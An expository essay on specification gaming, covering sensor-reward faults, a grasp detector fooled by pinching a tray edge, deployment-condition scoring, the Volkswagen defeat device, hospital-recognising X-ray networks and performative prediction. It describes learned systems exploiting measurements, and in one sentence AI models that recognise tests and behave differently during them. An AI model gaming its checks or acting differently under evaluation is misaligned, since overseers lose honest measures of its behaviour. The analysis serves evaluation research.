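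All seven tasks ran in simulation, and the programs added points to the reward when certain conditions held instead of simulating a working accelerometer or optical-flow camera. The results show that a learning algorithm can find such a fault once it exists, but not how often a real robot's sensors would distort its reward in this way.

Simulation gave the researchers the value of R*, which they would not have had on a robot. This mattered most in a grid-world task where an agent waters tomatoes that dry out at random. One cell contains a bucket, and an agent standing there sees every tomato as watered. The safeguard worked only when the researchers gave it a model of the grid that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. In a real greenhouse, supplying that model would require measuring the tomatoes some other way.

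These faults also reverse the usual roles of simulation and reality in a sim-to-real test. A walking robot trained in an ordinary simulator would never develop the stamping gait, because the simulated speed is exact. The gait could appear only if the robot kept learning with its own inertial sensor, because stamping would then raise its score.

### A grasp detector that passes the test

In this invented example, which uses common parts, a robot arm has to pick up a 200-gram carton from a tray and place it in a box. Its grasp detector counts a success when the fingers stop before fully closing while the motors are still pushing. The policy trains in a simulator with the same detector and learns, in many of its attempts, to pinch the raised edge of the tray next to the carton, which the detector also counts as a success.

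The detector gives a success rate of 95% in simulation. In 200 attempts on the real arm, it counts 186 successes, or 93%. The transfer gap is 2 percentage points, so the behaviour easily passes the sim-to-real test. Somebody then puts a scale under the box, which shows that the carton arrived in 80 of the 200 attempts, or 40%.

The result on the scale can be written as

true success on the arm = score in training − transfer gap − detector error on the arm

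40 = 95 − 2 − 53

The sim-to-real test measures the 2-point gap between the simulated and real success rates but misses the 53 points of false successes in the real rate. At least 106 of the detector's 186 successes were false, but about the same proportion were presumably false in simulation, so the errors cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. Running more attempts would make the estimate of the gap more precise without revealing the false successes.

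The simulator records where the carton is, so the designers could have found the mistake before they used the arm by checking whether the carton ended up in the box. The choice of measure mattered more here than the choice between simulation and hardware.

The solution is to judge the policy by an outcome measure that is independent of the training signal, as the scale is here. Over thousands of attempts, training selects for whatever behavior makes the detector count a success, including behavior that triggers the detector's mistakes. It doesn't select for errors in the scale, which may be off by a few grams, but by about the same amount whether the policy grasps cartons or pinches trays.

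A scale is also a physical channel. Weight bends a metal part, a sensor measures the strain, and software turns the strain into a number. A robot arm that leaned on the box with the right force would produce a reading of 200 grams. Few attempts are likely to do this by accident, but it could become common if the designers added the scale's reading to the reward.

The scale can lose some of its independence even if its readings never enter the reward. Suppose the designers train fifty policies and keep the one with the best result on the scale. This favours any policy that happens to produce a falsely good reading, just as choosing the best gait from a few simulators favours one that benefits from the simulators' errors. The designers could use a separate measure for the final choice, such as a person's count of the cartons in the box. That person would need a better view than the raters had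 of the simulated gripper.

An instrument can also affect what it measures, as Layzell found with the circuit that worked only while his oscilloscope was connected. An independent measure that works perfectly may still leave out something the designers care about. A crushed carton weighs as much as an intact one, so designers who want the contents undamaged will have to open some cartons.

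## Deployment conditions as the reference

A scale under the box counts the cartons that one arm delivered in one laboratory, but the designers probably want to know how many cartons such arms will deliver in their customers' warehouses. The rival to the sim-to-real test therefore takes the deployment conditions as the reference, meaning the range of hardware, places, users and inputs for which people intend the system. Under this proposal, physical and simulated trials both count only to the extent that they resemble the intended use. The deployment conditions are physical for a robot arm, but for an agent built to win at *Doom* they are games of *Doom*.

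### Two ways to score a range of conditions

Let D be the set of conditions of intended use, and let p(e) be the share of use that takes place in condition e, so that the shares add up to 1. J(π; e) is the average score of policy π in that condition. Designers can judge the policy by its average over D,

J_D(π) = Σ p(e) × J(π; e)

or by its worst result in any condition,

W_D(π) = min J(π; e)

and accept it if the result reaches a threshold they have chosen. The average requires them to estimate the shares, while the worst case requires only a list of conditions. The worst case can never exceed the average, so at the same threshold it is the stricter rule. If D contains one condition, such as a single laboratory robot, the two rules agree and the proposal reduces to the sim-to-real test.

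The average has the same form as the objective in domain randomization, but D describes where people will use the system, so improving the simulator would not change D.

A hypothetical warehouse robot moves crates between shelves. Most of the floor is dry, some gets wet on rainy days, and one ramp leads to the loading bay.

| Floor | Share of use | Success rate | Failures per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
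| Dry | 90% | 98% | 18 |
| Wet | 8% | 60% | 32 |
| Ramp | 2% | 20% | 16 |

The average is 0.90 × 98 + 0.08 × 60 + 0.02 × 20 = 93.4%, and the worst case is 20%. With a threshold of 90%, the robot passes under the average rule and fails under the worst-case rule. A trial on a dry laboratory floor would give 98% and reveal neither result. If the simulator also gave 98%, the transfer gap to the laboratory would be zero, but the gap to the average over D would be 4.6 percentage points.

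The choice between the rules depends on how serious a failure is. If a failed run means a worker picks up a crate, the company mainly cares about the total number of failures, and 66 in 1,000 runs may be cheaper than a better robot. If a failure on the ramp means a loaded robot rolls down into the people below, a good record on the dry floor can't make up for it. A company could reasonably apply both rules, with a threshold for the average number of crates delivered and a separate worst-case limit for collisions.

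Both rules also depend on how the company runs its trials. If it picks 50 runs at random from a normal month, there is about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of them includes the ramp, and the average would then come out too high. The company can avoid this by testing each floor separately and weighting the results afterwards. A worst-case rule understates a policy because it picks the lowest of several noisy scores, just as training in a few simulators overstates one by picking the highest. If ten robots each truly succeed 95% of the time and each makes 20 runs, there is a 54% chance that at least one of them scores 85% or less.

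The average also depends on the share of runs in each condition. In a warehouse where ramps make up 7% of the runs and dry floor 85%, the same robot would average 89.5% and fail the test, even though the laws of physics are the same there.

Neither score by itself is enough to identify an exploit. The robot may fail on the wet floor because its wheels slip, which is an ordinary weakness. Or it may have learned to steer by the reflections of the ceiling lights in the polished dry floor, a physical quirk that water and slopes disturb. The table could be the same in both cases, so somebody would have to look at how the robot moves to tell them apart, as with the three walkers.

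### Thompson's operational envelope

Thompson worked towards this kind of test in the late 1990s. His tone discriminator tolerated the temperatures at which it had evolved, and its population adapted quickly to a new part of the chip, so he planned to widen the range of conditions.

In his 1997 plan, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips of the same model, taken from separate batches so that they would differ as much as possible. Heat pumps would hold the chips at different temperatures, and the supply voltage would vary over the permitted range. A candidate's score would depend on how well it worked under all these conditions. The extra tests would not take longer, because the chips could run in parallel. Thompson suspected that generalising might be easier for evolution than specialising, but he warned that success was "not certain", since the circuits could never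 be tested under every combination of conditions.

He described a version of this apparatus, the "Evolvatron", in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, as Thompson (1998) titled the paper. It came with a stated operational envelope, an explicit list of the conditions under which a circuit must work. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, list what it covered:

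- temperature and power supply
- variations in fabrication and packaging
- the surrounding electronics
- the load on the output
- the circuit's position on the chip

Several of these had already caused trouble for evolved circuits. For example, the list would have covered the soldering iron that kept Layzell's oscillator running, if someone had counted it as surrounding electronics.

Thompson started with the final population from the original experiment and evolved it further on five chips kept at the limits of the operating envelope. Testing at the limits saves effort if the conditions in between are easier, but they may not be. According to Gordon and Bentley, some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. This is encouraging because the original circuit had made errors outside a 10 °C range, but the experiment covered only one task on one family of chips, and a manufacturer would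 want more than robustness in most cases.

Thompson returned to the problem with Layzell, and Thompson and Layzell (2000) published the results as *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. The task was the same. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of lecture slides about the experiment, give the scoring rule. Each candidate ran on four chips at once, and its score was

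F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

where E is the difference between the circuit's output for the two tones on one chip, less a penalty for output that kept switching while the tone stayed the same. This is the worst-case rule applied during training. Under an average, a circuit that was perfect on three chips and useless on the fourth would earn three-quarters of the available points, and a change that improved it on its best chip would count as progress. Under the minimum it earns nothing until it works on the fourth chip as well.

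The search was much simpler than in 1997. Thompson and Layzell kept one circuit at a time, made three random changes to its connections and undid the changes if the score got worse. The resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and tolerated changes in temperature, though nobody could explain exactly why it worked. The scoring may not be the only reason the circuit was robust. The 1997 circuit had no clock, but in the later experiment each cell could evolve to follow one or not. A clock signal that stayed steady as the chip warmed would have made a robust circuit easier to find.

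Testing under a wide set of conditions doesn't always produce a general solution. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's success with Miller and Thomson's attempt to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. Miller and Thomson scored candidates on only some of the possible inputs, and no general multiplier evolved, even when they chose a new random set of inputs every generation. One difference, also noted by other researchers whom Gordon and Bentley review, is how well a circuit's result on one test predicts its results on others. A circuit that works at both ends of a temperature range has a good chance of working in the middle, but one that multiplies 3 by 5 correctly may still get 6 by 7 wrong.

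Most engineers cover a range of conditions by keeping to the digital design rules that Thompson's circuits were free to break, rather than by testing. In return, the manufacturer guarantees that any circuit within the rules will behave the same on every chip. Thompson had to rely on trials instead, and these can't be shared out among chips to save time, since chips differ. Whitley and colleagues, who needed about 3.5 seconds to load each candidate onto a newer chip, found this a major obstacle to their experiments.

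The deployment conditions D can include more than hardware, even for a circuit. Gordon and Bentley describe work by Stoica and colleagues, whose evolved transistor networks worked on the chip but sometimes failed in software. A sim-to-real test would not flag such a circuit, because it works on the chip. Stoica and colleagues treated the failure as a portability problem. In each generation they evaluated some circuits on the chip and others in simulation, so designs had to work in both, which made the simulator part of D.

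Electronics on some space missions face temperatures below −220 °C or above 470 °C, according to NASA Tech Briefs (2004), and a single circuit that works across the whole range is hard to build. The NASA record *EHW Approach to Temperature Compensation of Electronics* (EHW stands for evolvable hardware) proposes evolving several circuits instead, each for part of the range. The system then has to detect when it is leaving the conditions that suit its present circuit and switch to another, whereas circuits in the Evolvatron did not have to detect the temperature.

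### The operational design domain

Makers of automated vehicles face the same requirement. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines "operational design domain" (ODD) in J3016, its vocabulary for driving automation, last revised in 2021. A driving system's ODD is the set of operating conditions its maker designed it for, including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. A separate international standard, ISO 34503, sorts operating conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed).

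The vehicle's maker writes the list, and a regulator may then make it binding. In June 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer its Drive Pilot system on certain highways in daylight at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. To deploy such a vehicle in California, a maker must disclose the ODD and certify that the vehicle can't operate in autonomous mode outside it.

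The level of automation determines what happens when a vehicle leaves its ODD. J3016 defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 2 and below, a person supervises the driving constantly and has to deal with the change. At level 3, the system drives without supervision but asks the person to take over when it is about to leave the ODD. At level 4, the system must reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder, without anyone's help. A level 5 system has no ODD limits and must drive wherever an ordinary human driver could.

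UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, puts these duties into law. It permits the system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h. When the system can predict that its permitted conditions will end, for example at a motorway exit, it must issue a takeover request early enough for the car to stop in time if the driver does nothing. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

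Like Thompson's envelope, an ODD therefore lists the conditions in which engineers should test the system. It also limits the system while it runs, so engineers should test whether the system recognises the edge of the ODD. If fog lies outside a car's ODD, a car that drives badly in fog does not fail the test as long as it handed over safely beforehand, but it does fail if it didn't notice the fog and kept driving, however good its record in clear weather.

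The warehouse company could likewise take the ramp out of the robot's domain, so that the robot stops there and calls a worker. Over the remaining conditions its average rises slightly, to 94.9%, but it still fails the worst-case rule because its worst case is now the wet floor, at 60%. The benefit also depends on how well the robot recognises a ramp. Suppose it detects nine ramps out of ten and mistakes dry floor for a ramp 5% of the time. In 1,000 runs it would call a worker correctly 18 times and needlessly 45 times, and it would drive onto the ramp twice. Failures on the ramp would drop from 16 to about 2, but workers would be interrupted 63 times.

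Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) makes a system easier to approve without improving it. The maker chooses which conditions the ODD covers, and can leave out those its system handles badly. A narrow ODD is misleading unless the vehicle stays inside it once customers are using it.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a physical emissions test but exceeded the legal limit on the road. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and harm the lungs. The US limit for these cars was 0.07 grams per mile. To check it, a laboratory puts the car on a dynamometer, a bench with rollers under the driven wheels, and a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments collect the exhaust. The engine, exhaust and instruments are all real, but the car stays in place.

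*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, a 2014 study by a West Virginia University team for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on five routes in California, which included motorways, city streets and hills. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit, or about 1.0 to 2.5 grams per mile, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit on a test bench at the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes but exceeded it on a hilly rural one.

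The BMW's results on routes other than the hilly one suggest that the portable instruments were not simply reading too high, and that a diesel car could meet the limit on the road. Its result in the hills shows that a car can exceed the limit because the road includes conditions that the bench schedule leaves out. Volkswagen at first gave a similar explanation for its own cars' emissions, citing technical problems and unexpected conditions of use. A transfer gap of 20 or 30 times makes that explanation less plausible but doesn't disprove it.

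The US Environmental Protection Agency gave the actual cause in a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, after Volkswagen admitted it. The cars' software compared steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure with the pattern of the official test. If they matched, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a "road calibration" that made the controls less effective, and emissions rose to 10 to 40 times the permitted level, depending on the kind of driving. The notice covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States.

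Engineers wrote this switch deliberately, so it differs from a trick that an optimizer finds by chance. It is still an exploit if the regulator counts as the task's designer and the bench measurement as the stated objective. AI models that recognise tests and behave differently during them raise a similar worry.

The sim-to-real test cannot describe what went wrong, because the behaviour had already passed on hardware. The cars tested on the bench later polluted the roads with the same engines. The bench can fairly be called a kind of simulator, with rollers in place of a road, and that is why the road was the better guide. But poor physics did not cause the regulator's mistake, since the car really did emit less than 0.07 grams per mile on the rollers.

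After Volkswagen recalled the cars for a supposed repair, the Californian regulator's engineers devised a bench test that repeated one phase of the official schedule over and over. Nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the test went on. The car was still on rollers in a laboratory, but the fault now showed because its driving no longer matched the official test. The software distinguished between the test it recognised and all other driving, even when that driving took place indoors.

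US law already uses deployment conditions as the reference for vehicle emissions. It defines a "defeat device" as software or equipment that makes emission controls less effective in conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use", with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. A regulator applying this definition has to decide what normal use includes, and the answer plays the role of D in the formulas above.

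European rules have since included more of D in the test. Since September 2017, new types of car in the European Union have also had to pass an emissions test on public roads, measured with portable instruments. As first introduced, the rules allowed trips at temperatures from −7 to 35 °C and altitudes up to 1,300 metres, with roughly equal shares of city, rural and motorway driving. Every valid trip had to comply, which is close to a worst-case rule, but the threshold was looser, at 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Emissions in the hottest, coldest and highest parts of the range were divided by 1.6 before being compared with the threshold.

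Volkswagen's remedy for the original switch led to a dispute that was only about the range of conditions in which it worked. The company's software update for its European cars cleaned the exhaust fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C and the car was below 1,000 metres. Austrian courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether this was also a defeat device. In July 2022 the Court ruled that it was, because colder weather and higher roads are normal in the Union. A car with the update could have passed a real road test on a mild afternoon and exceeded the emissions limit on the same road on a winter morning.

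## One site, many sites and the conditions the designer meant

Thompson's tone discriminator depended on one corner of one chip, which caused no problems while the circuit stayed there. Other systems depend on a feature of the place where people use them. If we judge a system by its deployment conditions, this dependence should be acceptable, because the feature is present whenever the system runs. Hospitals are a useful test case because they differ in their scanners, patients and routines, and medical researchers disagree about how much a system's failure at another hospital should count against it.

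### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

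| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When Zech and colleagues pooled the test images from NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931, far above its result at either hospital alone. This happened because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from NIH. The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and in nearly three-quarters of these pairs the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861.

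The networks could have used this rule, because a network can tell where an image comes from. One trained to name the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the system.

To test whether networks used such clues, the researchers assembled groups of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but one would expect this pattern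 from networks that learned to recognise the hospital.

Later studies found the same problem in other data. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four X-ray collections and nine diagnostic labels. They added a second hospital's images to the training data and tested on both hospitals. In 43% of 108 comparisons, accuracy fell for the worst-served group, such as the healthy patients of one hospital. In most of these cases, accuracy rose for patients whose label could be guessed correctly from their hospital alone and fell for the rest. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* describes similar behaviour in cancer images. When the training data contained only one type of tumour from a centre, networks more often mistook that centre's other tumours for it.

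Testing at a second hospital doesn't always reveal a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites a study in which networks detected COVID-19 from the patient's position during the scan. The study concluded that testing on outside data was not sufficient. The cue will also work at other hospitals if very ill patients lie down for their scans there.

Failure on outside data doesn't prove that a model learned a shortcut either. In *Mask of Truth*, networks trained on images with the diseased region removed did little better than chance on such data, but networks trained on only the diseased region often did just as badly.

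### A cue that works at the place of use

Suppose Mount Sinai wants a network only for its own patients. The hospital is the same for every image, so its identity can't help the network, but there are other local cues. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with its colours inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

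A network that gave ward patients higher scores would be right more often at Mount Sinai until someone replaced the scanners. It would pass the deployment test, but it would be of little use to a doctor who already knows which ward the patient is on. The designers would presumably reject it for that reason, even if its accuracy never dropped.

The deployment test does better with another of their examples. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network can learn to detect the condition by looking for the tube. The cue could work in every hospital that treats the condition this way. But new patients in an emergency department don't have a tube yet, so the network would miss them. Testing at more hospitals would not expose this fault if they all supplied images of treated patients. Testing on untreated patients, the ones doctors need to diagnose, would expose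 it.

### The dispute over local testing

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, object to treating success at many hospitals as the goal. They imagine that hospital A builds a system to identify patients at high risk of a contagious infection. The system works well on new patients there but badly at hospital B, because only hospital A has a programme that controls antibiotic use.

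Futoma and colleagues see no reason for hospital A to stop using the system. They require it to keep working on future patients there, which they call temporal generalisability, and argue that whether it must also work elsewhere depends on its purpose. In their view, the demand for universal systems often produces mediocre results at many hospitals instead of good results at one. They make an exception for research into the causes of disease, where local practice shouldn't influence the findings.

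External validation means testing a model on data from a different place from its training data. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers often choose the external data because they are available, and that one or two such tests are weak evidence of how the model will perform at the next hospital. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between those cities.

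They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, then run it in "silent mode", recording its predictions and comparing them with what happened to the patients. The hospital can adjust the model using these results, and should repeat the tests for as long as the model is in use. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model. After critics questioned its local performance, the developer announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

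Others defend testing at many sites. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology* calls independent validation at several centres "the non-negotiable minimum standard", because models may rely on surgical clips or a scanner's noise. *Toward universal representations of the living* recommends that developers look for physiological features that hold across hospitals, since workflows and coding practices change. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021) warn in *Generalisability through local validation* that repeatedly underrepresenting regions with little data may perpetuate global health inequity. Local validation could add to that inequity, because a clinic with few records can't test a model well on its own.

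Much of this dispute is about what D contains. A hospital deciding whether to switch on a system needs results for its own patients, which a trial in Indiana can't supply. A company selling the system to 500 hospitals needs results for all of them, so a trial at Mount Sinai alone isn't enough.

But a test elsewhere can be useful to a single hospital, because it may uncover a dependence that local results hide. The system's failure at hospital B showed that it relied on the antibiotic programme. Futoma and colleagues note that hospital A should therefore update the system if it ends the programme. Hospital A's own scores would have revealed the dependence only after the programme had ended and patients had received bad predictions.

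### Drift at a single hospital

Conditions at one hospital also change without any such decision. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during the study, yet none kept the performance it had shown before deployment. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, often declined first. A poorly calibrated model can still rank patients in the right order, even if the patients it rates at 20% risk have a true risk of 35%.

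Missing and delayed data were more strongly associated with the decline than changes in the patients were. This was an observational study of four anonymous systems, so it can't show how common the problem is or prove what caused it.

Other evidence on drift is mixed. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, in which 91% got worse over time, but cautions that decline isn't inevitable and that the figure doesn't apply directly to pathology. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC stayed near 0.70 for 19 weeks, varying between 0.66 and 0.74. Hospitals have to monitor their own systems to know which pattern they follow, but the review also reports that only 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored their AI systems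 after introducing them in 2024.

For the deployment proposal, this means D has to cover a period of time even when it covers only one place. A test in March samples only part of that period, and by December the hospital may record its data differently.

### Conditions that nobody considered

The conditions of use can also differ from the intended ones because they include something the designers never thought about. For such cases, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments she had in mind when she wrote it, rather than as a definition of what she wanted everywhere.

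In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot, Rob, to travel to a target. She expects grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours quick routes and prefers dirt to grass. Rob then encounters lava. Alice's reward was never meant to cover lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in.

Rob could instead work backwards from the reward to Alice's wishes:

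1. Alice has a true reward, which consists of weights w* on features of a route, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. The value of a route is each weight times its feature count, added up.
2. She writes down a stated reward, w̃. In the training environment, this leads Rob to behaviour with average feature counts φ̃.
3. She is more likely to write a particular w̃ if the resulting behaviour is good by her true reward: P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃). The constant β is larger for a more skilful designer.
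4. Rob applies Bayes' rule to get the probability that her true weights are w: P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w). Here P(w) is Rob's belief before he sees w̃, and Z(w) adds up the exponential term over all the rewards Alice could have written.

The training map contains no lava, so the lava count is zero whichever reward Alice writes. The lava weight therefore affects neither the exponential term nor Z(w), and Rob learns nothing about that weight. He does learn about grass, because the map contains grass and the stated reward leads him to avoid it.

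In an invented example, each dirt cell scores −1, and Rob thinks a lava cell's true weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The direct route crosses two dirt cells and two lava cells, while a detour crosses eight dirt cells. Alice's stated reward happens to give lava a weight of 0, so the direct route scores −2 and the detour −8, and a robot that follows it literally drives into the lava. Averaging over the three possible weights doesn't help, because their average is also 0. Rob avoids the lava only if he compares the worst cases, which are −22 for the direct route and −8 for the detour.

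Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning for this reason. In their simulated grid worlds, it kept the robot out of lava more often than following the stated reward literally did. It still worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each cell. Every method did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

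Another of their tests resembles the X-ray problem. The robot has two sensors whose readings match on every terrain in training, but on lava one of them gives the reading it gives for the target. A reward based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot can't tell which one Alice meant to use. It heads for a target that both sensors identify. In the pooled X-rays, signs of lung disease and a technician's marker both predicted pneumonia. A network that reasoned like the robot would be unsure about an image where the two conflicted, and could refer it to a doctor.

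The method has drawbacks. A robot that plans for the worst case would also avoid good things that Alice hadn't thought of, such as "a giant pot of gold". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers. The method also assumes that Rob's prior includes something close to the true reward, and that a simple formula describes Alice's mistakes. The original version used only linear rewards, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops that restriction for the true reward.

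Rob must also know which environments Alice considered. If she keeps no record of them, he can't tell whether her reward left out lava because she didn't mind it or because she never thought of it.

### Conditions that the system changes

So far, D has not depended on which system is in use, but a system can change the conditions in which people then judge it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, so the bank charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. Similarly, the reference for a policy π becomes D(π), so a different policy would be judged against a different reference.

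Their simplest example is a biased coin, which can also be described in terms of loans. Without the bank's influence, 70% of a high-risk group and 30% of a low-risk group would default. The bank's model predicts 50% + θ for the first group and 50% − θ for the second, and its decisions shift the true rates in the same directions by a fifth of θ. The table shows the high-risk group's rates and the average squared error (lower is better) for three models.

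| Model | Predicted default | Actual default | Error in the original conditions | Error in the conditions it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the original conditions (θ = 0.20) | 70% | 74% | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| Stable (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| Lowest final error (θ = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 0.228 | 0.183 |

The last model is the least accurate in the original conditions and overstates the risk even in the new ones. But it has the lowest final error because it pushes the two groups further apart, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict.

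Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, divide a model's final error into its error under existing conditions and the change in error caused by shifting those conditions. They call reducing the first part "learning" and reducing the second "steering". For the last model, steering removes almost a fifth of the original error. A bank that judged its models only by their final error would choose this one, although its advantage came from changing the borrowers' circumstances.

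The middle model is performatively stable, which means refitting it to the new data gives the same model. Repeated retraining approaches this model, moving θ from 0.20 to 0.24, then 0.248, and so on towards 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the population's response to the model is weak enough and the loss function is suitably curved.

Recent work has relaxed these conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches a stable mixture of models no matter how the population responds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies how to find such mixtures with few deployments.

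But stability is poor evidence that a model is good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected after deployment never contradict them. The bank would see a forecast of 75% and a default rate of 75%, and wouldn't learn that the rate would have been 70% without its model. As *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out, the framework of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't include the case where nobody deploys a model, so it can't define the effect of deployment. The bank needs data from that case for comparison, such as records that predate the model.

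A system can also change the outcomes it is judged against in a way that makes it look less accurate. Suppose a hospital's model raises 100 alerts, 60 of them for patients who would deteriorate without treatment, and doctors' prompt response prevents deterioration in 40 of the 60. Only 20 alerts then appear to have been correct. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When a model made treatment more common by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% below its true value.

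Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many patients the treatment saved. The correction recovered the true figures in simulation, but it depends on knowing every factor that affects both treatment and outcome. Hospitals could instead withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients, but that is hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts.

Using the system may even remove the people who check it. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that when radiologists stop reading the X-rays that a system classifies as normal, hospitals lose the audits that compare one reader with another. It suggests having radiologists read a random sample of these images.

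### Whether the choice of D is circular

A critic can object that the deployment proposal is circular. People use a reference environment to find out whether a behaviour does what the designers intended, but the choice of D already depends on what they intended. The cases above support this objection. Physics doesn't determine whether D should contain one hospital or 500, and the mathematics of steering doesn't distinguish a bank that raises default rates from a hospital that prevents deaths, though the hospital wants the change it causes.

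The objection is right that the test again depends on intent, but that doesn't make it empty. A hospital can define D as its emergency department over the next two years without knowing how a network will perform there, and the network may then fail.

The sim-to-real test requires the same kind of choice, since every hardware trial takes place in some room, on some machine, on some date. People who run the test often don't state their choice, which makes it hard to challenge. If they listed the conditions, others could dispute them. For example, a radiologist could point out that patients arriving in the emergency department don't have chest tubes. Hospital B could have seen from such a list that hospital A's system assumed an antibiotic programme.

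This reply depends on how people use the list. If the designers write it after they have seen the results, they can narrow it to suit their system, as carmakers can. An independent reader can spot some omissions, but not a condition that nobody has thought of, such as Alice's lava.

A list of places and times also can't rule out every unwanted method. The network that recognises Mount Sinai's wards would do well under all the conditions the hospital might list. To reject it, the hospital would need a further requirement, such as ranking patients correctly within each department. Recognising the department wouldn't help the network do that, and the hospital could test the ranking with the X-rays it already has.

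## Software agents whose deployment is a live computer system

An X-ray network produces a score and a doctor makes the decision, but other AI systems act directly on computers. Developers connect a language model to tools that let it run commands, edit files and browse the web, and the resulting agent may repair a company's code or configure its servers. Physical hardware does not provide a separate test for such an agent, because its programs always run on real processors.

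Developers usually train and test these agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a mistake affects nobody else. Unlike a robot simulator, a sandbox actually carries out the agent's actions, such as deleting a file. But it lacks the people around a live system, including the users who depend on the file, the programmers who maintain the code and the owners who decide who may access the system. The deployment conditions D of a software agent must therefore include these people as well as the machines.

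### Tests that a program can pass without doing the job

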